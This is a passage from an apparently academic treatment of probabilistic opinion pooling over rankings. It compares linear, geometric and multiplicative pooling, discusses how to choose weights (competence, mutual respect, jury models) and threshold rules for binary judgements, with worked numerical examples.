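One reply is that the weights should change when the group learns the trial result. The first expert thought the result likely and the second thought it unlikely, so the first has earned more influence. Suppose the group multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the result, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Pooling the updated opinions with these weights gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, the same as pooling first and then updating.

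Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Howard Raiffa (1968) and defend it with an example of two people at a horse race. Both people start with equal weight, but one is confident that a certain horse won the day before and the other doubts it. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the first person has the better record, and Elkin and Pettigrew think the two people's weights should reflect this.

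The new weights also follow from Bayes' rule if one treats each weight as the probability that its owner's opinions are the right ones to follow. That makes sense for a panel of experts, although an increase from 0.5 to 0.8 is large for a single success. It makes much less sense for other kinds of weight. Shareholders do not lose shares when they misjudge a trial, and friends who count equally would not normally lose part of their vote for guessing the weather wrong. Such groups have to accept that pooling before and after learning the evidence can give different results, or agree in advance when they will pool.

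A further problem arises because each individual is certain of their ranking. In the running example, the second individual ranks b above a. If the group learns that a is above b, this person cannot apply Bayes' rule without dividing by zero. The new weights are still defined, with the second individual's falling to 0 and the other two rising to 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62 and 0.25 / 0.65 ≈ 0.38. The degree for b over c drops from 0.75 to 0.62. But this is harsh, since a judge who has ranked 18 proposals would lose all influence because of one mistake in 153 comparisons. If the group then learns that c is above b and that a is above c, nobody has any weight left.

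Inconclusive evidence does not change the beliefs of people who are already certain. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if a is above b as it is otherwise. If the three individuals update before pooling, their degrees of belief stay at 0 and 1, and the group's degree for a over b stays at 0.65. If they pool first and then update the group's degree, it rises to 1.30 / (1.30 + 0.35) ≈ 0.79.

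A group that has kept only its pairwise table may be unable to update in either order, because pairwise degrees often do not determine conditional ones, as an earlier section showed. It then has to go back to its members' full opinions.

### Learning what everyone thought equally likely

Gordienko and colleagues look for cases in which the order does not matter even with fixed weights. They call the requirement that it not matter dynamic rationality. Their work responds to an impossibility theorem about groups that update yes-or-no judgements. They prove that linear pooling is dynamically rational if the group learns only propositions to which all members gave the same nonzero probability. In the drug example, if both experts had given a over b a degree of 0.5, both orders would have led to 0.60.

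Gordienko and colleagues call such propositions the group's common ground, and they call learning fair when it stays within the common ground, because the news then benefits everyone equally. In their example, three people with equal weights all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that population ageing is straining health and pension systems, but they disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that the claim about ageing is true, their degrees of belief that new policies are needed become 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43. The average is 0.67, which is also the group's degree of belief if it pools before learning. They then learn that tax revenue is insufficient, another point on which they had agreed, and the group's degree of belief becomes 0.75 whether it pools before or after learning.

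The second step works because the three people also agreed on how likely it was that the claims about ageing and tax were both true. Without that, the first piece of news could have ended their agreement about the second. The theorem therefore requires the common ground to include conjunctions, which a pairwise table does not contain.

Fair learning is a severe restriction because it excludes news about anything on which the experts disagreed, which is often the news a group most wants. The theorem has no practical use when people submit only rankings, because if they all give a comparison the same nonzero degree, that degree must be 1 and they have nothing to learn. Gordienko and colleagues plan to relax the common ground assumption.

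### Shared judgements of independence

Two propositions are independent for someone if learning that one is true would not change that person's degree of belief in the other. The probability that person assigns to both being true is then the product of their separate probabilities. This kind of independence is different from the independence condition on pooling methods.

Linear pooling can make two comparisons dependent for the group even when they are independent for each person. Suppose two people with equal weights submit the rankings a, b, c, d and b, a, d, c. Each person is certain about whether a is above b and whether c is above d, so the two comparisons are trivially independent for each of them. The pooled degrees for a over b and c over d are both 0.5, so if the comparisons were independent for the group, the pooled probability that both are true would be 0.25. It is 0.5, because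 the first person accepts both and the second rejects both. For the group, learning that a is above b would make it certain that c is above d.

The same thing happens with graded opinions. Suppose one expert gives each of two comparisons a probability of 0.8, the other gives each 0.2, and both consider the comparisons independent. They then give the joint event 0.64 and 0.04. With equal weights, its pooled probability is 0.34, but independence would require 0.25, the product of the two pooled probabilities of 0.5. According to a theorem that Elkin and Pettigrew trace to Robert Laddaga, Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, linear pooling preserves two people's shared judgement of independence only if one of them has all the weight or they agree on the probability of at least one of the two propositions.

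How much this matters depends on whether the group needs probabilities for conjunctions, and the preference agenda contains no conjunctions. In the example with two rankings, the pairwise table would be the same if the group were split equally among the four rankings (a, b, c, d), (b, a, c, d), (a, b, d, c) and (b, a, d, c), but the joint probability would be 0.25. A group that reports only pairwise degrees therefore does not contradict its members.

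Suppose a foundation has promised a bonus if projects a and c both turn out better than their rivals, b and d, so it needs a joint probability. Elkin and Pettigrew cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that groups which lose shared judgements of independence can accept bets that lose money whatever happens. A foundation that always bets at its pooled probabilities avoids this, because those probabilities are coherent. But if it also treated the two comparisons as independent, as its experts do, it might buy a bet on the joint event at 0.34 and sell the same bet at 0.25, losing 0.09 of the stake for certain.

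Dietrich and List doubt that a group should preserve every shared judgement of independence. They would keep those that reflect causal connections but not accidental ones. There is also a case for the correlation that pooling introduces. If a turns out to be better than b, the first expert's record improves and the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The degree for c over d then becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which equals 0.34 / 0.5. The group's view of c and d changes because it has learned something about whom to trust. That is reasonable if both comparisons require the same skill, but much less so if a and b are chemistry projects and c and d are history projects.

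### Agreement for incompatible reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that unanimous preferences do not always deserve respect. He calls unanimity spurious when people agree on a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end the traditional way of life, which they would welcome. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact, as they want.

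For example, two friends are choosing between the coast and the mountains, exactly one of which will be hot. The first friend wants heat and is 80 per cent sure the coast will be hot. The second wants cool weather and is 80 per cent sure the coast will be cool. Each expects to enjoy the coast with probability 0.8 and the mountains with probability 0.2, so both rank the coast first. The pooled degree of belief for the coast over the mountains is therefore 1, whatever the friends' weights.

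If the friends instead pooled their beliefs about the weather with equal weights, each place would have a 50 per cent chance of being hot. Exactly one of them will get the weather they want wherever they go, so their combined reasons don't favour the coast.

Mongin connects examples like this with a theorem about groups whose members maximise expected utility. If the group must also maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference, under some technical conditions the result is a form of dictatorship or a contradiction. He also thinks that spurious unanimity can arise when nobody is uncertain. For example, everyone may know that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Some people may want only the first effect and others only the second, but if each side cares more about the effect it likes, both will support the bridge.

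Mongin argues only that such unanimity gives an outside observer no reason to adopt the shared preference, not that the group should prefer the opposite. His argument is strong against an international organisation that funds the bridge because everybody wants it. It is weaker against the two friends, who are choosing for themselves, since anyone who sent them to the mountains would be overruling both. If the pooled degree is a share of support, it is also correct, because all the weight favours the coast.

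The problem is harder to dismiss for degrees of belief. *Confidence, aggregation and decision* (Hill, 2026) describes two central bankers who agree there is a 0.09 probability that an interest rate rise will have only a limited effect on both the labour market and real estate. One is optimistic about the labour market and pessimistic about real estate, and the other is the reverse. Hill's numbers also fit three alternatives.

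| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a, b, c | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ranking c, a, b | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Ranking b, c, a | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Ranking c, b, a | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Degree for a over b | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Degree for b over c | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Degree for a over c | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both experts think that a is above c only if b lies between them. The first doubts that a is above c because b is probably below c, and the second doubts it because a is probably below b. Each has a degree of belief of 0.09 that a is above c, so linear pooling returns 0.09 with any weights. But suppose the first expert specialises in comparing a with b, and the second in comparing b with c. If the group followed each expert on their own subject, it would give 0.90 to a over b and 0.90 to b over c, and the triangle inequality would then require at least 0.80 for a over c.

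In *Part two*, Dietrich and List propose pooling basic propositions first and letting the results constrain the rest. That would help here if a over b and b over c were the basic comparisons, but a ranking does not show which comparisons its author started from. Hill's method accounts for how confident each person is, or deserves to be, on each issue. Linear pooling is the special case in which each person's confidence is the same on every issue. Hill's method can give a value other than 0.09, but the group first has to assess each member's expertise on each issue.

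### Multiplying instead of averaging

The main alternatives to linear pooling multiply probabilities. Both start from each individual's probabilities for complete rankings. Geometric pooling gives the ranking r the probability

π(r) = k × π₁(r)^w₁ × π₂(r)^w₂ × … × πₙ(r)^wₙ,

where the weights again sum to 1 and the number k makes the probabilities of all the rankings sum to 1. The pairwise degrees follow from these probabilities as before.

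Multiplicative pooling is meant for people who have separate evidence. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, supposes that everyone started with the same probabilities, p(r), and then updated on private information. Dividing a person's current probability for a ranking by p(r) measures how strongly their information supports it. The group can multiply p(r) by all these ratios, which gives

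π(r) = k × π₁(r) × π₂(r) × … × πₙ(r) / p(r)^(n−1).

The members do not have to describe their information, but the formula assumes that, given the true ranking, each member's evidence is independent of the others'.

For example, suppose two people are each 70 per cent sure that a is above b. If both started at 50 per cent, each has found evidence in favour, and the formula gives about 84 per cent. If both started at 90 per cent, each has found evidence against, and the formula gives about 38 per cent. Linear pooling gives 70 per cent in both cases.

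Geometric pooling satisfies external Bayesianity. When the two drug experts learn that a is above b, each deletes the rankings with b above a and rescales the rest, and the normalizing constant k offsets the rescaling. If each expert had divided the remaining probability for a over b equally between the rankings a, c, b and c, a, b, geometric pooling would give b over c a probability of about 0.66, whether the experts updated before or after pooling.

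Multiplicative pooling also passes this test when the group learns a fact for certain, but it can overcount weaker evidence that everyone has seen. Suppose two people start at 1/2 for a over b, then read the same report, which is twice as likely to appear if a is above b, and each moves to 2/3. Geometric pooling leaves the group at 2/3, whereas multiplicative pooling raises it to 4/5 because it counts the report twice. If they had read two separate reports of equal strength, 4/5 would have been right. Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when all the information is shared, and say that a mixture of shared and private information needs a more complicated method.

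| Does the method … | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| give the same result in either order when everyone learns a fact? | No | Yes | Yes |
| do so for shared evidence that is inconclusive? | No | Yes | No |
| always preserve shared judgements of independence? | No | No | No |
| judge each pair separately? | Yes | No | No |
| keep every degree on which all members agree? | Yes | No | No |

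(The answers assume fixed weights and at least two people with influence.)

The last row has an advantage in Hill's example. With equal weights, geometric pooling gives each of the four rankings a probability of 0.25, so the degree for a over c rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Multiplicative pooling gives the same result if the experts started with equal probabilities for the four rankings. But neither method helps the two friends, because both preserve unanimous certainty.

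Changing a probability that everyone agrees on can also be a drawback. In the earlier rain example, both people gave the same probability of no rain, but geometric pooling changed it.

None of the three methods gives the right answer in an urn example from Mongin. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. One ball in ten is white, and a is above b exactly when the number of white balls drawn is even. Both people draw white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each gives a over b a degree of 0.1. An observer who knows the set-up can infer from these reports that both balls were white, so a is certainly above b. Linear and geometric pooling return 0.1, and multiplicative pooling gives about 0.003, which is even further from the truth. Multiplicative pooling's assumption fails here because, once we know whether the number of white balls is even, we can tell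 the colour of one person's ball from the other's. Mongin notes that the problem disappears if the two people tell each other their probabilities, since each can then work out what the other drew.

### What happens with raw rankings

Multiplicative pooling, like geometric averaging, fails when rankings conflict, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0. In the running example, every ranking gets 0 from somebody, so all six products are 0 and multiplying them by a number k cannot make them sum to 1. Dietrich and List avoid this by allowing only opinions that give every possibility a positive probability.

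A group could try to meet that condition by adding a little doubt, for example by assuming that each individual is 95 per cent sure of their own ranking and gives 1 per cent to each of the other five. The table shows the results of geometric pooling with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for this amount of doubt and for one hundredth of it.

| Probability for each other ranking | a over b | b over c | c over a |
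|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.46 |

The choice of doubt even determines whether the probability of c over a is above or below one half. As the doubt shrinks towards zero, the probability of the ranking a, b, c approaches 1 because the first individual has the largest weight, and the other two individuals lose all influence.

Multiplicative pooling is just as sensitive to how the group counts its members. With 1 per cent of doubt, equal starting probabilities and three individuals, it ignores the weights and gives each cyclic comparison about 0.66. If the weights stand for blocs of 40, 35 and 25 people, it makes a, b, c nearly eight billion times as probable as any other ranking, because it treats forty identical ballots as forty independent pieces of evidence. Linear pooling gives 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60 in both cases and doesn't require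 an estimate of the doubt behind each ballot.

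## Where should the weights come from, and are the pooled degrees accurate?

The theorems behind linear pooling establish only that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In a 1986 review of the field, quoted by Dietrich, Christian Genest and James Zidek complained that "no definite indications can be given concerning the choice or interpretation of the weights". Some proposals for choosing the weights aim at fairness and others at accuracy, and weights that serve one aim may serve the other badly.

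### Equal weights or better judges?

Equal weights can be justified in two ways. Voters and friends count equally because of their standing, regardless of what they know. On an expert panel, equal weights are a fallback when nobody can tell who is better. For example, Martini and Sprenger (2015), in *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, imagine an economist and a political scientist forecasting China's growth over the next fifty years. The economist has a good record on economic indicators, and the political scientist has a good record on political upheavals. Which record matters more depends on what will drive China's growth, which is part of what they disagree about.

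Weights based on evidence about competence can help even if they aren't exactly right. Martini and Sprenger describe a model in which people estimate a quantity, such as the size of an animal population, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variance of each person's errors. If one person's variance is 1 and another's is 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected squared error is 1.25 with equal weights, 0.80 with the best weights, and about 0.91 with more cautious weights of 0.65 and 0.35. In this model, weights between the equal ones and the best ones never do worse than equal weights.

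The risk analyst Roger Cooke obtains such evidence by asking experts "seed questions" from their own field, for example about the maximal efficiency of a particular gas turbine, and weighting the experts by their scores. A funding agency could similarly ask its judges to rank old proposals whose results it now knows. It would have to assume that skill at judging old proposals carries over to new ones. Martini and Sprenger also see no general method for choosing good seed questions.

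### Mutual respect

If no outsider can grade the members of a group, they can grade one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot studied such a model in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner defended it in 1981 as a rational way to reach consensus. Each member divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including themselves, and then replaces their opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions. The group repeats this until everyone agrees. Suppose the three individuals in the running example divide their weight as follows.

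| | To the first | To the second | To the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First individual gives | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Second individual gives | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Third individual gives | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Their degrees for a over b start at 1, 0 and 1. They are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60 after one round, and 0.76, 0.51 and 0.67 after two. They converge on 0.65, because this pattern of respect leads to the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These are the only weights for which each individual's weight equals the sum of the respect that all three give them, with each person's respect multiplied by that person's own weight. Respect therefore counts for more when it comes from someone whom others respect. For example, the first individual's weight is 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.40.

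Lehrer and Wagner argue that refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which would be dogmatic. This supports one round of averaging, but the case for further rounds is less clear. One answer is that the disagreement left after the first round is of the same kind as the original. But unless the members exchange reasons between rounds, they have learned nothing new about a and b. Another answer is that later rounds bring in people's skill at recognising experts, then their skill at recognising those who recognise experts, and so on. Martini and Sprenger reply that nobody could rationally consider fifth- or sixth-order expertise as important as expertise about the question itself.

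They also worry that respect often depends on reputation, age or gender. They think the model is better suited to matters of preference among people who respect each other than to questions of fact. It would then suit the three friends' holiday but not the grant panel, although friends who believe everyone should count equally don't need it.

### The chance of being right

A weight can also be a probability. Suppose a museum has three lists of the order in which a painter finished the works a, b and c. It knows that exactly one list is authentic, and gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being the authentic one. If the lists are the rankings in the running example, the painter finished a before b exactly when the first or the third list is authentic, which has probability 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. Linear pooling gives the correct probability here because each list's weight is its probability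 of being authentic.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, state that averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies, each report gives the probability for its own case, and the weights are the probabilities of the cases. In their example, someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English city or the American one. The probability of "yes" is 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other. If the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall probability of "yes" is 0.55.

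The same two numbers lead to different answers when they arise in other ways.

| What 0.3 and 0.8 are | Formula | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| answers for two equally likely cases, of which one applies | average | 0.55 |
| opinions from independent evidence, starting from 0.5, with both people reporting the square of the odds their evidence justifies | geometric pooling | 0.57 |
| opinions from independent evidence, starting from 0.5 | multiplicative pooling | 0.63 |
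| chances that two attempts succeed, where the better attempt succeeds whenever the other does | maximum | 0.80 |
| chances that two independent attempts succeed | probabilistic sum | 0.86 |

(In the last two rows, the question is whether at least one attempt succeeds.)

Tammet and colleagues measured the cost of using the wrong formula by simulating bettors who split their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their pooled probability, at even odds. When the reports came from independent evidence, a bettor who averaged them had about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as one who multiplied them. The opposite mistake, multiplying when only one case applies, was almost as costly. Counting correct yes-or-no answers would reveal neither mistake, because for any two reports the equal-weight average and the multiplicative formula give probabilities on the same side of one half.

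A panel of judges rarely resembles the museum's lists. The condition must be that exactly one judge is worth following and the others match the truth only by luck. It cannot be that exactly one judge is right, because two judges who submit the same ranking are either both right or both wrong. Somebody must also have submitted the true ranking. The weights must be the probabilities after the group has seen the rankings, so a judge who puts an obviously flawed proposal first should already have lost weight.

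### Weights as trust

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, asks what people must believe about a colleague if they respond to that colleague's opinion by averaging. Suppose a judge is 60 per cent sure that a is better than b, and is about to hear a firm yes or no from a colleague. The judge thinks the colleague will say yes with probability 0.8 if a is better and with probability 0.3 if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the judge's degree of belief to

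0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8,

and a no lowers it to 0.3. Linear pooling gives the same two results if the colleague's weight is 0.5, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

This weight is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes, 0.8 − 0.3. Romeijn calls the difference truth-conduciveness, a term from research on juries. It is 1 for someone who never errs and 0 for someone whose answers are unrelated to the truth. To find it, one can ask the judge how likely the colleague is to make each of the two possible mistakes and subtract both probabilities from 1, which here gives 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5.

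Romeijn prefers this reading to treating a weight as the probability that someone's opinion is correct, because it is unclear what would make an opinion such as "60 per cent" correct. Rankings avoid this difficulty because they are either right or wrong. The two readings are close, since the colleague behaves exactly like someone who knows the answer with probability 0.5 and otherwise says yes with probability 0.6.

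Averaging matches Bayes' rule only if the judge expects the colleague's opinion to equal their own on average, as it does here. This condition soon fails with several colleagues. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5 and consults two independent colleagues, each right 70 per cent of the time and with a truth-conduciveness of 0.4. If one says yes and the other says no, their answers cancel out and the judge should end at 0.5. But a judge who averages after each answer ends at 0.42 if the yes came first and at 0.58 if the no came first. Romeijn notes that the order of consultation affects the weights, and leaves larger groups to future research.

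### Independent judges

Condorcet's jury model shows how far the average can be from the correct probability. Suppose a and b are equally likely to be the better alternative, and each judge independently picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. With equal weights, votes of 2 to 1 and 20 to 10 for a both give a pooled degree of 2/3. But by Bayes' rule, each vote for a multiplies the odds on a by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and each vote for b divides them by 7/3. The odds on a are therefore 7/3 after the first vote, a probability of 0.70, and (7/3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784 after the second, a probability of about 0.9998.

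The pooled degree is calculated from vote shares alone, but the correct probability depends only on the size of the lead. Votes of 2 to 0 and 51 to 49 each have a lead of two and make it 84 per cent probable that a is better, but their pooled degrees are 1 and 0.51. Changing the weights cannot correct this in general, because if three such judges all vote for a, the pooled degree is 1 with any weights, while the correct probability is 0.93.

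The average does better when judges share their sources. Suppose 30 judges rely on three independent reports, ten judges per report, and each report points to the better alternative 70 per cent of the time. A vote of 20 to 10 then contains no more evidence than a vote of 2 to 1. The correct probability is 0.70, which is close to the pooled 2/3.

With three alternatives, a group cannot simply apply the jury formula to each pair. If three equally good judges submit the rankings in the running example, each comparison in the cycle has a 2 to 1 majority, and the formula gives it a degree of 0.70. These degrees sum to 2.1, but coherent degrees can sum to at most 2. The calculation needs a model of how judges produce whole rankings. One such model leads to the Kemeny rule, a voting rule described in a later section.

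### Log-odds weights

Judges usually differ in accuracy. For two equally likely alternatives and independent judges, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that a group decides correctly most often if it uses a weighted majority in which the weight of a judge with accuracy p is proportional to

log(p / (1 − p)).

Consider judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. With natural logarithms, their weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, or 0.73, 0.135 and 0.135 once they sum to 1. The first judge outweighs the other two together, so the group always follows that judge and is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79 per cent of the time. Weights proportional to accuracy (0.43, 0.29 and 0.29) would do no better than a simple majority, because the two weaker judges could still outvote the first. At least six judges with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to agree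 to outweigh the first.

Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, because the group should believe the opposite of what they say. Linear pooling does not allow negative weights. *A general theorem and eight corollaries in search of correct decision* (1984) extends the analysis to groups with prior leanings, and determines when the best rule is a simple majority, a weighted majority or the opinion of a single expert.

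Log-odds weights tell the group which side to choose, but averaging with them still does not give the correct probability.

| Judges who favour a | Pooled degree | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 0.95 |
| the first and one other | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| only the first | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The pooled degree is too high when the judges agree and too low when they differ. The group would get the correct figure by adding the unscaled weights for a, subtracting those for b, and converting the resulting log-odds into a probability.

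### Expertise that varies from pair to pair

A judge may know a lot about a and b but very little about c. Hill objects that linear pooling cannot take this into account, because it gives each person a single weight that applies to every issue. The objection applies to models as well as people. One climate model may represent clouds in more detail and predict rainfall better, while another represents plant and animal life more accurately and predicts ground temperatures better.

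Giving each pair its own set of weights would let the group defer to specialists, but it can make the pooled degrees incoherent. In an earlier section, the three individuals specialised in a and b, b and c, and c and a respectively, and deferring to them completely made the group certain of a cycle. Milder deference can also fail. Suppose each individual has a weight of 0.6 on their own pair and 0.2 on the others. The specialist and one other person then support each comparison in the cycle, so P(a over b), P(b over c) and P(c over a) are all 0.8. These sum to 2.4, which is impossible for any distribution over rankings. Hill recounts that researchers proposed weights of this kind around 1980 and that others soon found the resulting rules were not well defined.

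Hill's rule gives each person a separate weight on each issue, then selects the coherent probabilities that are closest overall to everyone's opinions. If distance is measured by squared difference, the three degrees of 0.8 each fall to 2/3. Equal weights would give the same table, so the specialists' extra influence cancels out in this symmetrical case.

The rule makes more difference for the two experts in the previous section. The first gave 0.90 to a over b and 0.10 to b over c, the second gave the reverse, and both gave 0.09 to a over c. If each expert gets a weight of 0.75 on their own speciality and 0.25 on the other's, the weighted averages for a over b and b over c are both 0.70. Coherence then requires at least 0.40 for a over c. If the group has little confidence in the 0.09 that both experts gave, Hill's rule returns close to 0.70, 0.70 and 0.40. If it has equal confidence in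 all three comparisons, the rule returns about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.19.

This flexibility violates independence, since the group's degree for a over b now depends on opinions about c. The group may even lose a certainty that all its members share. For example, if both experts had given a over c a degree of 0 instead of 0.09, the version with equal confidence would still assign it 0.13. A group that wants to respect specialists therefore has to decide whether doing so matters more than the conditions that led to linear pooling.

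### An argument from squared error

Another defence of averaging needs no assumptions about how judges make mistakes. It scores a table by its distance from the truth. Every true comparison has the value 1 and every false one the value 0, and the table's error is the sum of the squared differences between its degrees and these values over the three cyclic comparisons. Pettigrew's argument about the closest compromise uses the same measure, but for distance from the members' opinions. If a, b, c is the true order, the running example gives these errors.

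| | a over b | b over c | c over a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled degrees | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 0.36 | 0.545 |
| First individual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second individual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Third individual | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The weighted average of the individuals' errors is 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.2, more than twice the pooled error. Squaring is convex, so the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. The pooled error therefore never exceeds the weighted average of the individual errors, whatever the true order. In this example the gap is always 0.655, which is the sum of P × (1 − P) over the three comparisons. The gap is larger when the individuals disagree more.

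A group that would otherwise adopt a randomly chosen member's opinion has a good reason to average instead. But averaging can be worse than following the best member, since the first individual's error was 0. The inequality holds for any weights, so it can't be used to choose them.

The inequality also compares the pooled table with people who are treated as completely certain, and their errors are easy to improve on. Someone who knows nothing and gives every comparison 1/2 has an error of 0.75 whichever order is true. The pooled error is higher than that for four of the six possible orders, including the third individual's ranking of c, a, b, where it is 0.845. The inequality doesn't show that averaging is better than other formulas either. After the vote of 20 to 10, the average has a squared error of 1/9 on that comparison if the majority is right, whereas a degree of 0.9998 has almost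 none.

### Experiments with known orders

Psychologists have tested whether combined rankings are close to the truth. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014), in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, collected 23 sets of rankings from students at the University of California, Irvine. In one task, 26 students put the 44 US presidents in chronological order. In most of the others, students ordered ten items by a criterion such as city population or river length. In four tasks, up to 148 students made predictions, such as the final order of basketball teams.

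Lee and colleagues combined the rankings using the Borda count and a statistical model, then counted how many pairs each combined ranking had in the wrong order. The Borda count depends only on the pairwise degrees, as a later section explains. The model assumes that everyone perceives the same true scale with a different amount of random error. For the presidents, both methods did about as well as the best students. Across the other general knowledge tasks, the model's ranking was nearly always at least as good as most individual rankings, and the Borda count usually performed similarly. On the American football predictions, the model's ranking was more accurate than every participant's.

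But in a few tasks, including ranking European cities by population and putting the Ten Commandments in order, a sizeable minority of students did clearly better than the model. Shared misconceptions would explain this, since combining rankings cancels out only errors that differ from person to person.

The study also suggests how to find competence weights without seed questions. The model estimated each student's expertise from the rankings alone, and for many tasks these estimates had a correlation above 0.90 with the students' actual accuracy. The lowest correlation was 0.47, for a task about the hardness of materials. The method relies on good judges' rankings being close to the common order, so it would give more weight to people who share a popular mistake.

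Linear pooling treats each judge as certain of their ranking, an assumption that a larger experiment casts doubt on. Yoo, Escobedo and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitation and aggregation of multimodal estimates improve wisdom of crowd effects*, asked 600 online participants to order up to six images by the number of dots they contained, and then to guess each number. When participants saw the images one at a time while guessing, their guesses often contradicted their own rankings. For six images, the median correlation between the two orders was only 0.28, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no association. It rose to 0.47 when the images stayed in the order the participant had chosen, but the guesses then implied less accurate orders, so more consistent judges are not necessarily more accurate.

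Both experiments score only the final ranking, so they don't show whether comparisons with a pooled degree of 0.7 are true about 70 per cent of the time. Condorcet's model suggests that with many independent and competent judges they would be true far more often, but the tasks with widespread mistakes suggest that they could also be true less often. Lee and colleagues published all their raw rankings, so anyone could check by grouping the pairs by pooled degree and counting how many in each group are in the right order.

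## Can the collective degrees be turned into yes-or-no judgements?

Some groups have to report yes-or-no judgements, even if their collective degrees are accurate. A grant panel, for example, may have to record in its minutes that one proposal is better than another. Reporting a degree of belief of 0.65 that it is better would not tell applicants whether the panel judged it better.

The simplest method is to choose a threshold and accept "x over y" whenever P(x over y) exceeds it. The threshold has to be at least 1/2, or the group could accept both "x over y" and "y over x". On the share-of-support reading, a threshold of 1/2 amounts to majority voting on each pair. The running example gives quite different results at different thresholds.

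| Threshold | Comparisons the group accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | a over b, b over c, c over a | a cycle |
| 0.62 | a over b, b over c | no judgement on a and c |
| 0.70 | b over c | no judgement on two pairs |
| 0.80 | none | no judgement on any pair |

The first row is Condorcet's cycle, of a kind Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the friends are choosing between the coast, the mountains and a city, more than half the weight favours one of the others over whichever destination they choose.

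### How high must the threshold be?

The counting argument behind the triangle inequalities also works for longer cycles. A ranking satisfies at most k − 1 of the k comparisons in a cycle, so the group's degrees for them sum to at most k − 1. The degrees therefore can't all be higher than (k − 1)/k, and a threshold of (k − 1)/k rules out cycles of length k. With m alternatives, no cycle needs more than m comparisons, so a threshold of (m − 1)/m rules out all cycles.

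With m alternatives, any threshold below (m − 1)/m would let some groups accept a cycle. Suppose m equally weighted individuals rank the alternatives. The first ranks them in alphabetical order, the second moves the first alternative to the bottom, the third moves the first two to the bottom in the same order, and so on. The comparisons that place each alternative above the next, and the last above the first, form a cycle. Only one person rejects each comparison, so each has a collective degree of (m − 1)/m, and a group with a lower threshold would accept them all.

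Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, give the same formula for propositions of any kind. In their version, k is the size of the largest set of propositions that is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one of them is removed.

The safe threshold is 2/3 for three alternatives and 3/4 for four, but it rises to 17/18, or about 0.94, for the grant panel's 18 proposals. With seven equally weighted judges, a collective degree can exceed 17/18 only if all seven agree. A lower threshold that six judges could pass would be unsafe, because seven rankings can produce a cycle of seven proposals in which six judges rank each proposal above the next.

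A group might accept some risk of long cycles. Dietrich and List suggest that an inconsistency is less blatant when it takes more propositions to produce it. A threshold of 2/3 rules out cycles of three however many alternatives there are, but it allows a cycle of four in which each comparison has a degree of 0.75. A cycle of four is harder to notice than a cycle of three, but it still doesn't tell the group which alternative is best.

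### Missing consequences

The accepted comparisons can be free of cycles without being transitive. At a threshold of 0.62, the group in the running example accepts a over b and b over c, but not a over c, which has a degree of only 0.40. Since a over c follows from the other two comparisons, the group's judgements are not deductively closed, meaning that they do not include everything that follows from them.

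Raising the threshold makes this rarer, but every threshold below 1 fails for some group. If the threshold is 0.95 and the three rankings of the running example have weights 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, the group accepts a over b and b over c, which both have degree 0.97, but not a over c, which has degree 0.94. This happens because the two small minorities reject different premises but both reject the conclusion.

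### The lottery paradox

The same problem arises in a puzzle that Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A lottery has a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, you can be 99.9999 per cent sure that it will lose. If that is enough for belief, you believe that each ticket will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, even though you are certain that one will.

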